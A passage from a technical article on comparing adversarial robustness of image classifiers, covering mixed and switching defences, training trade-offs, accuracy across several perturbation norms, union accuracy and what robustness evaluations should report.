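under attack. A lead between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so α has to be at least one half. With α = 0.8, a lead of 0.25 is enough. The mixture inherits the robust network's protection on inputs where that network is confident and may lose it on the others. *MixedNUTS* (2024) builds on the same guarantee and transforms the robust network's outputs before mixing, without retraining either network. The price is that the system runs both networks on every input.

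### Switching and wide-range training

A defender cannot choose A when the perturbation is small and B when it is large, because the defender sees only the input x + δ. Without the original x, the defender cannot tell how large δ was. The same image could be an unaltered photograph or the result of an attack on a different one.

A defender could train a detector to estimate the perturbation's size and switch between A and B accordingly. But the detector, A and B together form a new classifier with its own robustness curve. An attacker can look for a large perturbation that fools A and that the detector misclassifies as small, so the new curve can lie well below the higher of A's and B's curves. Measuring the gap requires attacking the whole system. Dual randomized smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues that varies the noise from image to image, avoids this problem by certifying the switch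 as well as the label.

Switching between classifiers does work when it depends on information that the attacker can't influence. For example, a company could use A for images from its own cameras and B for uploads from strangers. The evaluator can then choose a classifier for each source separately, based on that source's mix of attackers.

The network by Hou and Liu that needs the perturbation size as an extra input faces the same limit, but its results still show how the choice of training sizes shifts accuracy between the two ends of the range. In their basic setting, training draws unperturbed images as often as images at each of the other sizes. Drawing them twice as often gave these results, in per cent, where the network always receives the correct size:

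| Network | Unperturbed images drawn | 0 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | as often | 92.1 | 80.4 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-18 | twice as often | 92.8 | 80.6 | 44.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | as often | 94.2 | 82.6 | 48.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | twice as often | 94.6 | 82.3 | 46.6 |

The change raised the smaller network's accuracy both on unperturbed images and at 8/255. For the larger network, it raised accuracy on unperturbed images by 0.4 points but lowered it at 8/255 by 1.6 points. A training recipe that improves both accuracies on one architecture may improve one and reduce the other on a different architecture, so the evaluator has to measure the network that will be used.

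### Several norms at once

The same questions come up when an attacker can choose between norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models in several norms. Their average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy in ℓ∞ alone, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Models trained against ℓ∞ were consistently weakest in ℓ1.

The average and the worst norm can favour different classifiers. These are robust accuracies in per cent for three CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, at the reference sizes:

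| Model | Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 9.5 | 70.1 | 67.9 | 49.2 | 9.5 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 | 45.1 | 36.0 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 43.6 |

C4 has a higher average accuracy than C9 but a lower minimum. The average makes sense if the attacker's norm is random, for instance because different attackers have different tools. An attacker who knows the classifier and can use any norm will choose the one it is least robust to, and C4 would then classify fewer than one image in ten correctly. Here there is no need to choose between the two measures, because C11 has the highest average and the highest minimum of all 20 models, although its developers trained it against ℓ2 only.

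The lowest of the three accuracies can still overstate robustness, because an attacker can use ℓ1 on one image and ℓ∞ on the next. The relevant figure is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under attack in every norm. *S2O* calls this union accuracy and notes that it can't exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm. For C11 it is at most 43.6%, and calculating the exact value requires the results for each image. *Generalist++* (2025) instead uses "union" for the average of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracies, which is 69.0% for C4, so readers should check which definition a paper uses.

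Union accuracy also depends on the perturbation size chosen for each norm. *S2O* reports it for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes of 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and again for 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The second set strengthens the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attackers but not the ℓ1 attacker, so it is less favourable to models trained against ℓ1, even though it may appear to favour all-round robustness.

To get one curve for several norms, the evaluator can divide each image's distance in each norm by that norm's reference size and keep the smallest result for each image. Sorting these values gives the share of images that survive when the attacker may use any of the norms at up to t times its reference size. Two such curves can also cross, and the same rules apply.

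### What a comparison should report

Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who tests a defence to justify the limits on the attacker, report accuracy without an attack, describe every attack with its settings, and release the model and code. They also warn against following their checklist blindly. When two curves cross, or might cross, a reader needs the following:

- **Distance.** The norm or other measure, the scale of the inputs and, for several norms, the ratio between their sizes.
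- **Range.** The smallest and largest sizes, the reason for each, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing any results.
- **Attacks.** The methods, steps and restarts used on each classifier, and evidence that both curves had stopped falling. Certified curves belong in the report too, with clear labels.
- **Curves.** Both complete curves, starting with accuracy on unperturbed inputs.
- **Uncertainty.** A band around the difference between the curves, calculated from the same images for both classifiers. A claim about training methods also needs the results of each training run.
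- **Crossings.** Every stretch in which the order reverses or remains undecided, not just the crossing nearest the reference size.
- **Decision rule.** What the evaluator assumes about the attacker, the rule or weights that follow from it, and how far the weights would have to change to reverse the choice.
- **Distances for each image.** With these, a reader who expects a different attacker can apply other weights without running the attacks again.
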